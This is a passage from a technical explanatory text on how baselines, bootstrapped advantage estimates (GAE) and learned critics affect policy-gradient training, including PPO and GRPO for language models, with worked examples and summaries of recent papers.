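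Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call these behaviors committal and non-committal in *Beyond variance reduction*, and show that the difference can determine whether learning succeeds. Most of their analysis concerns the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. In a simple choice between actions, this means dividing the update by the probability of the action taken, so a rare action can cause a very large change.

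Chung and colleagues ran an experiment 15 times with each baseline, using three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy strongly favored the worst action and took the best one less than 1% of the time. With a baseline 0.5 below b*, policies settled quickly on a single action, sometimes the one with reward 0.7. With a baseline 0.5 above b*, every run approached the best action, though sometimes slowly. Some runs with b* itself also settled on the 0.7 action, while all the runs with V approached the best one.

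V did better here than the minimum-variance baseline, b*, because it was higher. As a policy improves, it takes good actions more often, and their squared gradients shrink. This makes the covariance in the formula for V negative, so V is higher than b*. In the small task, V was 9.9 and b* was 9.1.

Chung and colleagues proved that with three actions, the natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline converges to a wrong action with positive probability. With a different baseline, it converges to the best action with probability 1, despite higher variance. That baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so every update makes the best action more likely, whichever action the agent takes.

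A similar pattern appeared in a task with many steps, a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. Goals in the two nearer rooms were worth 0.3 and 0.6, and a goal in the farthest room was worth 1. Over 50 runs, agents with lower baselines settled on a policy sooner and tended to earn less. With a baseline 1 below b*, they got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more, but their policies stayed too random to be fully optimal. All the agents used exact action values, so errors in a learned critic cannot explain the difference.

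In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Chung, Thomas and four co-authors later proved that for the natural policy gradient, the variance of the update grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without V as a baseline. The policy can converge to a wrong action without a baseline, but with V it converges to the best action with probability 1. The expected shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Because the variance is unbounded in both cases, a reduction in variance cannot explain the difference.

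Their explanation starts with a run of bad luck in which the agent repeatedly takes the same inferior action. Without a baseline, each positive reward reinforces that action by a similar amount, and the probability of taking any other action shrinks exponentially. It can shrink so fast that the agent has a real chance of never trying another action.

With V as the baseline, the reinforcement weakens as the policy becomes more certain. If the agent almost always takes one action, the value of the state is almost equal to that action's reward, so their difference is close to zero. The probability of trying something else then falls no faster than 1/t. Because the sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, the agent is guaranteed to eventually try another action. The paper calls this reducing the "aggressiveness" of the updates.

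The guaranteed result may take a long time to reach. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which was worth 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best. The policy took about eight million updates to move away from the second-best action. The proofs also use the true V, so they don't establish that a learned critic with large errors would have the same effect.

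### Ordinary policy gradients

The ordinary policy gradient needs this protection less, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes certain. When the agent goes left with probability 0.9, the gradient of the log-probability of going left is 0.1, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The natural policy gradient divides by the quantities that would have made the update small.

In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that the ordinary gradient converges to the best action in single-decision bandit problems without any baseline if the step size is small enough, again with an expected shortfall that shrinks as 1/t. The variance of the update stays bounded and falls as the policy becomes certain. A baseline improves the constants in these results by narrowing the range of the numbers that multiply the gradient. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the convergence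 result to any constant step size. Both proofs assume that no two actions have the same average reward.

The traditional account of baselines, that they make learning less noisy but the agent can eventually succeed without them, is more accurate for ordinary policy gradients. However, Chung and colleagues found that an ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could stay near a wrong action for a long time, although they had proved that it would converge in the two-action case.

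A sensible baseline can also slow learning. Mei and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions in which the policy initially gave the best action a probability of only 0.03 or 0.02. The agent learned more slowly with the average of past rewards as the baseline than with no baseline. It mostly took an inferior action, so the baseline settled near that action's reward. When the agent did try the best action, the reward was only slightly above the baseline, so the update raised that action's probability less than it would have without a baseline.

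Practical algorithms fall between these cases. TRPO takes natural-gradient steps but limits how far each one can change the policy. PPO takes several ordinary gradient steps per batch and uses clipping. None of these proofs covers either algorithm with a learned critic and a deep network. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that critics barely reduced the noise, yet were associated with almost ten times more reward. The results above suggest that these critics may have helped partly by keeping the agents from repeating whatever they had just done, though the study did not test this.

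## The critic as a forecast of the rest of the episode: bootstrapping and advantage estimates

Subtracting a baseline still leaves the observed return in the actor's update. The critic has more influence when the algorithm bootstraps, as in the A2C update, where the actor learned from the critic's prediction of 10 for state A instead of the payoff of 20 or 0. This removes the payoff's noise without changing the average update if the critic is exact, but any error in the critic's prediction carries over into the actor's update.

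### From one step to the whole episode

The one-step estimate of an action's advantage is the TD error:

Â⁽¹⁾ = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) = δ_t

The two-step estimate waits for one more real reward before it turns to the critic:

Â⁽²⁾ = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_t)

This equals δ_t + γδ_{t+1}. The prediction for s_{t+1} enters the first TD error with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same cancellation happens at every later step, which means that the k-step estimate is the sum of the first k TD errors, each discounted by its distance:

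Â⁽ᵏ⁾ = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}δ_{t+k−1}

If k reaches the end of the episode, the only prediction left is V(s_t), and the estimate is the return minus the baseline.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) avoids choosing a single k by averaging all of these estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave it its name and analyzed it, though the formula had appeared in 1998. Each estimate gets λ times the weight of the one before it, where λ is between 0 and 1:

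Â = (1 − λ)(Â⁽¹⁾ + λÂ⁽²⁾ + λ²Â⁽³⁾ + …)

The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. The TD error from l steps ahead, δ_{t+l}, is part of every estimate that covers more than l steps. Its total weight is therefore (1 − λ)(λ^l + λ^{l+1} + …) = λ^l, multiplied by the discount γ^l that it already has. So the whole average reduces to one discounted sum of TD errors:

Â = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

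An algorithm can compute the advantage estimates in a single backward pass through the episode, because each step's estimate is its TD error plus γλ times the next step's estimate. The estimate is the one-step TD error at λ = 0 and the full return minus the baseline at λ = 1.

In the small task, the estimate for the first move is its TD error plus λ times the TD error at the payoff. With left and right equally likely and an exact critic, the actor's updates are:

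| Episode | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, A pays 20 | +5.25 | +2.75 | +0.25 |
| Left, A pays 0 | −4.75 | −2.25 | +0.25 |
| Right, B pays 18 | −4.25 | −2.00 | +0.25 |
| Right, B pays 0 | +4.75 | +2.50 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 22.63 | 5.66 | 0 |

With the best possible baseline, the agent still needed about 1,450 episodes to estimate the gradient with a standard error of 0.125. At λ = 0.5 it needs about 360, and at λ = 0 a single episode gives the exact gradient. In larger tasks the variance never reaches zero, because the next state is often random and different actions have different effects, but it still falls as λ decreases.

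### Which step mattered

Bootstrapping also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused an outcome. For example, a program might write a proof in six steps and earn 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise. In one attempt, the second step is a good idea, the fourth is an error, and the proof fails. The table shows an accurate critic's predictions before and after each step, and the resulting advantage estimates with no discounting.

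| Step | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.11 | −0.5 |
| 2 (good idea) | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.21 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.9 |
| 4 (error) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.75 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 (reward) | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

At λ = 1, every step in the failed proof becomes less likely, including the good idea. Over many proofs, the good idea would still become more likely, because proofs containing it succeed more often. At λ = 0, the actor learns from one failed proof that the second step raised the chance of success and the fourth lowered it. The TD errors add up to −0.5, the actual return of 0 minus the first prediction of 0.5, so they divide the error in that prediction among the steps.

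Schulman and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, for some function Φ of the state. This does not change any action's advantage. If Φ is the critic's prediction, the shaped reward is the TD error. With an exact critic, an action changes the expected shaped reward only at the step where the agent takes it. Later TD errors contribute only noise, so a small λ can safely discard them.

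### When the forecast is wrong

Now suppose the critic values B at 11 when its true value is 9, while its predictions for A and the start state remain correct. The average update for the first move becomes:

| λ | Average, exact critic | Average, B valued at 11 | Variance, B valued at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 22.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.72 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At λ = 1 the mistake has no effect, because the prediction for B cancels out of the sum. At λ = 0.5 it removes the actor's preference for left. At λ = 0 it reverses the update, so the agent learns to go right even though left gives more reward.

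Collecting more episodes with the same critic would not fix this. At λ = 0, 16 episodes are enough to estimate the gradient with a standard error of 0.125, but the estimate centers on −0.25, which has the wrong sign. The critic influences behavior most here, because its errors can determine which action the actor learns to choose.

Further training of the critic can correct the error. With a step size of 0.1, the average prediction for B comes within 1 of the true value after seven visits, and the one-step update then favors left again. An overestimate tends to get corrected because the actor visits B more often, which gives the critic more experience to learn from. Underestimates are harder to correct. If the critic valued A at 8, the actor would start to avoid A, and the critic would get less of the experience it needs to fix its estimate.

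If the critic overestimates B by e, the average update is 0.25 − 0.25(1 − λ)e. At λ = 0.95, the error would have to exceed 20 to reverse the update. Much smaller errors could reverse it if the payoff came many steps after B instead of one. If B were the first of 100 states before the payoff, and the critic overestimated all of them by 2, the errors would have a combined weight of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994, and the average update would again be about −0.25.

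### GAE in simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues called bias "more pernicious" than variance, because a biased algorithm can converge to a poor solution even with unlimited data. They treated γ and λ as two ways to reduce variance. A λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong, but a γ below 1 biases the gradient however accurate the critic is, if the goal is the undiscounted total reward. This probably explains why their best values of λ were lower than their best values of γ.

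The experiments used TRPO on pole balancing and on simulated robots with two or four legs. For the pole, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best, averaged over 21 runs. For the walking biped, the best range over nine runs was 0.96 to 0.99, and the robot learned a fast, stable gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. When the biped had to stand up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well. The one-step estimate, λ = 0, was too biased to perform well.

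Schulman and colleagues also computed the advantages before refitting the critic to the new batch. If they had refitted the critic first, a perfect fit would have made every TD error zero, leaving the actor with nothing to learn from.

### Long language-model outputs

PPO implementations for language models adopted λ = 0.95 from this earlier work. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The reward usually comes only after the last token, and γ is usually 1.

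Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before they answer. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.006 in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places earlier. For most tokens, the actor's update therefore depends almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when those predictions are poor. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under standard PPO, the model's responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the collapse to two faults in the critic.

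One fault was initializing the critic from a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. This is common practice, but a reward model tends to give unfinished text a lower score, so the critic's predictions rose as a response went on. Each rise produced a positive TD error even if the model had made no progress. These errors accumulated backward, so the earliest tokens got the largest advantages and the model learned to write shorter responses. The remedy was to pretrain the critic before training the actor, by sampling responses from a fixed policy and fitting the critic to the observed returns.

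The other fault was in the critic's training targets, which also used λ = 0.95. The final reward had little effect on the targets for early tokens, so the critic learned mostly from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues gave the critic a separate λ of 1, which makes its target the observed return, and kept 0.95 for the actor. They suggest that regression tolerates noisy targets better than a policy gradient does.

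On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6%. Pretraining the critic without separate lambdas raised this to 29.4%, and the two changes together reached 41.9%. They also varied the actor's λ with the critic's fixed at 1:

| Actor's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
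| 1 | 29.4% |

So relying on the critic to some extent was better than using the full return, provided that the critic had learned from real outcomes.

When λ is below 1, an inaccurate value function can bias the actor's update. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the actor can use any value function without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction for the current state, which is a baseline. The predictions for later states remain in the estimate, and they reversed the update when the critic valued B at 11.

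Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and let the actor's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

Roughly 1/(1 − λ) future TD errors count in an estimate. At a fixed λ of 0.95, that is 20, whatever the length of the response. The new formula makes it 5% of the response's length, so λ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. Compared with a fixed λ, this reduces noise in shorter responses and bias in longer ones. Advantages at the start of a long response still depend on the critic, because in a response of 10,000 tokens the final reward has a weight of about two billionths in the first token's advantage.

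The full method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for standard PPO. Removing critic pretraining cut the score to 11, removing the separate λ values cut it to 33, and returning to a fixed λ cut it to 45. These losses add up to more than the total improvement, so the effect of each change depends on which others are present. Four other changes, to the actor's objective and to how responses were sampled, had smaller effects.

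Practice in 2026 still varies. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes regression on a bootstrapped return as the typical way to train the critic, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) gives similar targets for PPO. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, instead train the critic on observed returns, keep its predictions within the range of possible rewards and use a length-adaptive λ for the actor. Because the critic is used only during training, they can also show it the reference answer or grading rubric, which the actor never receives. *T1* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, sets λ to 1 for both the actor and the critic. This removes bootstrapping and leaves the critic as only a baseline, but it is still trained for a full epoch before the first policy update.

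Observed returns are much noisier for some prompts than for others. Gonzalez (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that the noisier prompts can dominate the critic's updates and destabilize training. EasyPPO therefore divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's returns. It also trains the critic, but not the actor, on responses that hit the length limit. With these changes and smaller critic batches, its best scores exceeded standard PPO's by a relative 14.9% on coding, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on a search task.

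### Critics that miss changes within a response

A critic can distinguish good responses from bad ones without detecting where a response went wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with PPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To estimate the true value of an unfinished response, they had the same policy complete it between 128 and 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. They did this at 19 points in each of 64 responses.

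The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved or moved in the opposite direction. During PPO training, the critic's average prediction for a response became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and its predictions varied less within each response.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a grid task in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and its moves have partly random results. They could compare the critic's predictions with the true value of every square. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

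They propose two causes. When the reward comes only at the end and λ is 1, every token in a response has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error over the T tokens then splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

Here v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction for the response. The last term is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalizes any change within the response. In the failed proof above, the accurate predictions have an average squared error of 0.37. Predicting their average, 0.53, at every token would reduce this error to 0.28.

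Even with this penalty, flat predictions are not the best overall. If many responses passed through each state, training on their outcomes would move the critic's prediction toward the state's true value. But a language model rarely writes the same long passage twice, so the critic usually gets one outcome per state and has to generalize from similar states.

The second proposed cause is that neighboring states are too similar. They share all but one token, and Li and colleagues found very similar internal representations and gradients for them. Training on every token therefore repeats nearly the same update many times, which tends to move neighboring predictions together.

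To test a remedy, Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and added a fourth at 95% for very long responses. The actor's objective stayed the same. The critic's error, measured against the repeated completions, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

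Accuracy depended heavily on where the points were placed. Three random points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than training on every token. Random placement also limits the variance penalty to three predictions, so the penalty alone cannot explain the improvement. Covering the end of the response also mattered. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%.

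All these language-model runs used λ = 1, so the critic was only a baseline, and its flat predictions could not bias the average gradient from fresh samples. They could still do harm, because errors do not cancel exactly in a finite batch and can change which samples PPO clips. A lower λ would make the damage more direct. If the critic had predicted 0.5 throughout the failed proof, the one-step estimates would have been zero for the first five steps and −0.5 for the last, and the actor would have learned nothing about the good idea or the error. A search that used the critic to compare unfinished proofs would have the same problem.

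### One critic for several environments

A critic can also harm the actor's training even when it predicts as well as its inputs allow. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied agents that train on many versions of a task at once, such as different levels of a game. Designers usually want one actor that can handle every version, and they often also use one critic that doesn't receive the version as an input. The same observation can have different true values in different versions, so the critic learns to predict their average, which may be wrong for every version. Liu and colleagues call this error value mismatch.

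Their simplest example has an easy and a hard version, which are equally common and look identical. In the easy version, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0.9. In the hard version, they earn 0.2 and 0, so the first action is better in both. As the policy improves, the shared critic's prediction approaches 0.6. The worse action then gets an advantage of +0.3 in the easy version and the better action gets −0.4 in the hard version, so both signs are wrong. Separate predictions for each version, close to 1 and 0.2, would give the worse action about −0.1 in the easy version and the better action slightly more than zero in the hard version.

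At a fixed policy, the update is still correct on average, as with any baseline. For simple one-decision tasks with exact values, Liu and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best action with a shared baseline, separate baselines or none. With separate baselines, every update eventually makes the best action more likely, whereas with a shared baseline some updates continue to make it less likely. In the long run, these updates occur as often as the versions with below-average rewards. This extends the finding by Chung and colleagues that baselines affect learning through more than their effect on variance.

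GAE changes these offsets but generally does not remove them. At λ = 1, each estimate contains the full offset for the current state. At λ = 0, it contains the current offset minus the discounted offset for the next state, so a constant offset mostly cancels at every step but the last, while one that varies between states does not.

Liu and colleagues gave the critic, but not the actor, a label identifying the version of the task. One design used the label to adjust the critic's internal features, and another gave each version its own output layer. The clearest test was a pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity, 10 and 50, run 20 times. The shared critic's prediction for the starting position settled between the two values that the separate outputs learned. The average return rose to nearly the maximum of 200 with separate outputs, but stayed lower and varied more between runs with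 the shared critic.

Two controls support this explanation. When both versions had the same gravity, the label made no systematic difference. When gravity differed but every sample went through the same output layer, the extra layer did not help. Adding one learned constant per version to a shared critic recovered only part of the improvement, so the necessary correction varied by state.

The change also helped on harder tasks. A simulated walker trained on 100 terrains scored 90.7 on unseen terrains with a shared critic, 155.6 with adjusted features and 190.4 with separate outputs. Making the shared critic's network about five times larger did not close the gap. Across 16 video games, the two designs raised average scores on unseen levels by 21% and 41%, though results varied widely between games. Giving the label to the actor as well made the walker's performance collapse.

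The pole and walker experiments used λ = 0.95, so the shared critic's errors could have affected training through both the baseline and bootstrapping, and the results do not separate the two effects. The remedy depends on each version recurring often enough for the critic to learn its values. For a version that appears only once, the critic would need a description of how it differs from the others, such as the strength of gravity.

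## What a critic is worth, measured by training without one

The most direct way to measure what a critic contributes is to train the same kind of actor without one. Developers of language models have done this since 2024, mainly to save resources. A language model's critic is usually another copy of the model with a value output, so it needs about as much memory as the actor. The most popular replacement is a baseline computed from several attempts at the same task.

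### The group average as a baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses. The algorithm then compares each response's reward r_i with the group's average reward r̄:

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in response i gets the same advantage, Â_i, and the rest of the update resembles PPO's. Suppose a model attempts a proof eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in the two successful proofs gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the six failures gets −0.58.

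The group average estimates the value of the prompt, which is the start state. It includes the response's own reward, although a baseline is not supposed to depend on the actions being evaluated. This only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by σ_r, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts. A success gets an advantage of +1 if half the group succeeded, but +2.65 if it was the only success in eight. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

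According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps one fewer set of model weights in memory, but developers often run it with far more responses per prompt because each response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

GRPO also gives every step of a response the same advantage. In the failed six-step proof from the discussion of bootstrapping, if the group's average reward were 0.5 and GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, every step would get −0.5, including the good idea and the error. An accurate critic would give the steps after the error a smaller penalty, even if it served only as a baseline. With full bootstrapping, it would also give the good idea a positive advantage.

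If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get every response right in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 5% of the time will get every response wrong in 66% of groups. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* notes that this focuses learning on prompts of intermediate difficulty, but it also wastes more of the computation as the model improves.

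The same paper argues that GRPO becomes biased in tasks that give rewards along the way, because it compares the total return with the value of the start state instead of the current state. The resulting advantage estimates are off by the rewards already received and the difference between the two state values. But both depend only on what happened before the agent chose its action, so, like any other baseline, they don't change the average update.

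### Alignment and noise scale

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO have given conflicting results. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) applied group baselines to standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks and reported matching or beating PPO. Other studies found PPO stronger on longer control tasks and on language-model agents that act over many turns. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out that such comparisons typically use a single batch size (the number of attempts in each policy update). They varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same actor objective and differed in how they estimated advantages.

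PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive formula for λ, λ = 1 − 1/(α · H), where H is the episode length and α is adjustable. A smaller α makes PPO rely more on the critic. In a long episode, the final reward has a weight of less than 0.0001 in the first action's advantage when α is 0.1, about 0.14 when α is 0.5 and about 0.51 when α is 1.5. The critic always learned from observed returns.

Wei and colleagues describe each method with two numbers. The *alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Wei and colleagues use direction because common optimizers largely ignore the length of the gradient. The *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of the update from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of the average update.

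With a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise term, ν/B, but cannot raise the result above c. In an extreme example from the small task, the critic that overvalued B reversed the average update at λ = 0, giving an alignment of −1.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 attempts per batch, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

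B* = (c_PPO² · ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² · ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

In this example, the crossover B* is about 2,170. If PPO relied less on its critic, its alignment might rise to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, which would move B* to about 8,260.

Longer episodes should also delay the crossover. In REINFORCE, the update from one attempt is the final reward times a sum of H gradients, one for each action. These gradients are uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum grows in proportion to H. If the reward stays between 0 and 1 and the true gradient does not shrink, the noise scale grows at most in proportion to H. This bound may be loose and assumes no baseline, so Wei and colleagues also measured the noise directly.

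The measurements come from two control tasks, Pendulum, in which the agent must swing up a pole and balance it, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. About two million attempts at each checkpoint gave a nearly exact policy gradient for comparison. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The cosine formula predicted the measurements closely, with a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah.

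In HalfCheetah, PPO was always less well aligned than GRPO after the first few hundred updates. PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons, so at some checkpoints the critic lowered accuracy somewhat without reducing the noise.

### Where PPO led and where GRPO caught up

The training runs mostly followed the predicted pattern. In the table, "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at batch size 256 and every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO no longer led from that size onward, and the two methods tied at the largest size.

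| Task | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
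| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems with a single final answer and tested it on five benchmarks. The best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points with a batch of 4 and by 1.9 points with a batch of 16. GRPO had to divide these tiny batches into groups of two or four, which makes its baseline very noisy. At 64 and 256, PPO's best lead was only about a point. At 1,024, GRPO scored 48.3%, compared with 46.3% for the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and about 48% for the other two versions.

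The critic mattered more for terminal agents, which carry out tasks on a computer's command line over as many as 64 turns. Here the model had 4 billion parameters:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's largest lead was 5.9 points, at a batch size of 512, and all three methods were level at 2,048. Wei and colleagues tested each of these agents eight times but trained each only once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

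PPO with a batch size of 128 did about as well as GRPO with a batch size of 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. These figures leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Counting all of it toward this one run would bring PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, the two methods scored equally well, and GRPO took 18% to 29% less computation than PPO.

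In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also tested PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores stayed within 0.004 of those with α = 1.5, which adds a little bootstrapping, at every batch size. Keane and Gao had found that bootstrapping removed far more variance than a baseline did, but this small amount made almost no difference to how well the agents learned. Wei and colleagues did not run this test on language models, so it is unclear whether PPO's lead in the terminal tasks came from the baseline or from bootstrapping.

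The critics in these experiments also received information that the actors did not. In mathematics, they received the reference answer and a worked solution. For terminal agents, they received the grading tests and the intended final state of the computer. The extra information made little difference in mathematics, where removing it changed the average score by no more than 0.3 points. Its effect was not tested for terminal agents, so the 5.9-point lead may not carry over to tasks where the critic has no access to grading tests.

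### Estimating values with fresh attempts

Wei and colleagues tested particular critics, and a more accurate one might be worth more. The 2025 paper introducing the training method VinePPO checked PPO's critics on reasoning tasks against success rates from repeated completions, as Li and colleagues later did. The critics often misjudged unfinished responses and ranked possible next steps barely better than chance.

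VinePPO therefore replaces the critic with these fresh completions. Each update takes longer, but VinePPO surpassed the best accuracy of the methods it was tested against in fewer updates and less total time. This suggests that poor value estimates had been limiting PPO's performance. However, the completions take a lot of compute. If a response has an even chance of success, 10 completions give an estimate with a standard error of 0.16, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 100. VinePPO also has no network that learns from the results, so it has to estimate values from scratch for every new response.

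VinePPO does less well when attempts are long. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) trained agents for legal reasoning, document search and finding the relevant files in a code repository. They gave each method the same budget for generating text. With a 9-billion-parameter model, VinePPO scored below GRPO on all three tasks. On the search benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, VinePPO scored 46.6% and GRPO 48.2%.

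FOCUS generates extra completions from the points where they should reduce the critic's error most, then averages their results with the critic's prediction, which counts as one completion. If the critic predicts 0.9 and two completions fail, the new estimate is 0.3. The critic also trains on the results, which can improve later estimates.

FOCUS scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, 7.2 points more than GRPO, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 12.1 points. On legal reasoning, it led GRPO by 4.1 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and by 2.0 points with a 27-billion-parameter model, though the confidence interval for the larger model included zero. FOCUS also gives different credit to different segments of an attempt, and the main experiments did not test an ordinary critic with the same segments. The experiments therefore show that the whole system works better than GRPO, but not how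 much of the improvement comes from the more accurate critic.

### Giving the critic the answer

Another way to improve a critic is to give it information that makes prediction easier, as Wei and colleagues did. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) studied when this is safe for a critic used only as a baseline. The average update stays correct if, given everything that came before an action, the extra information is independent of that action. A reference solution meets this condition, but the response's own final reward does not. A critic that received the final reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

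They trained 4-billion-parameter models on several reasoning tasks with λ = 1. Critics with extra information always predicted returns better than ordinary critics, and the actors trained with them earned more reward in training. The largest gain was in Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn. An ordinary critic judging a partly filled grid has to work out whether it can still lead to a solution, which is close to solving the puzzle. A critic that is also given the solved grid can compare the two.

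One task, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, had no reference solution, so the critic instead received the other three responses in the group and their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average on this task, but the critic that received the other responses did better than both.

An ordinary critic was also worse than the group average in Sudoku. These critics had only 20 steps of pretraining, so they were probably poor guides early on. To deal with this, Venkatraman and colleagues developed TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

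b = (1 − ρ) · (average reward of the other responses) + ρ · V

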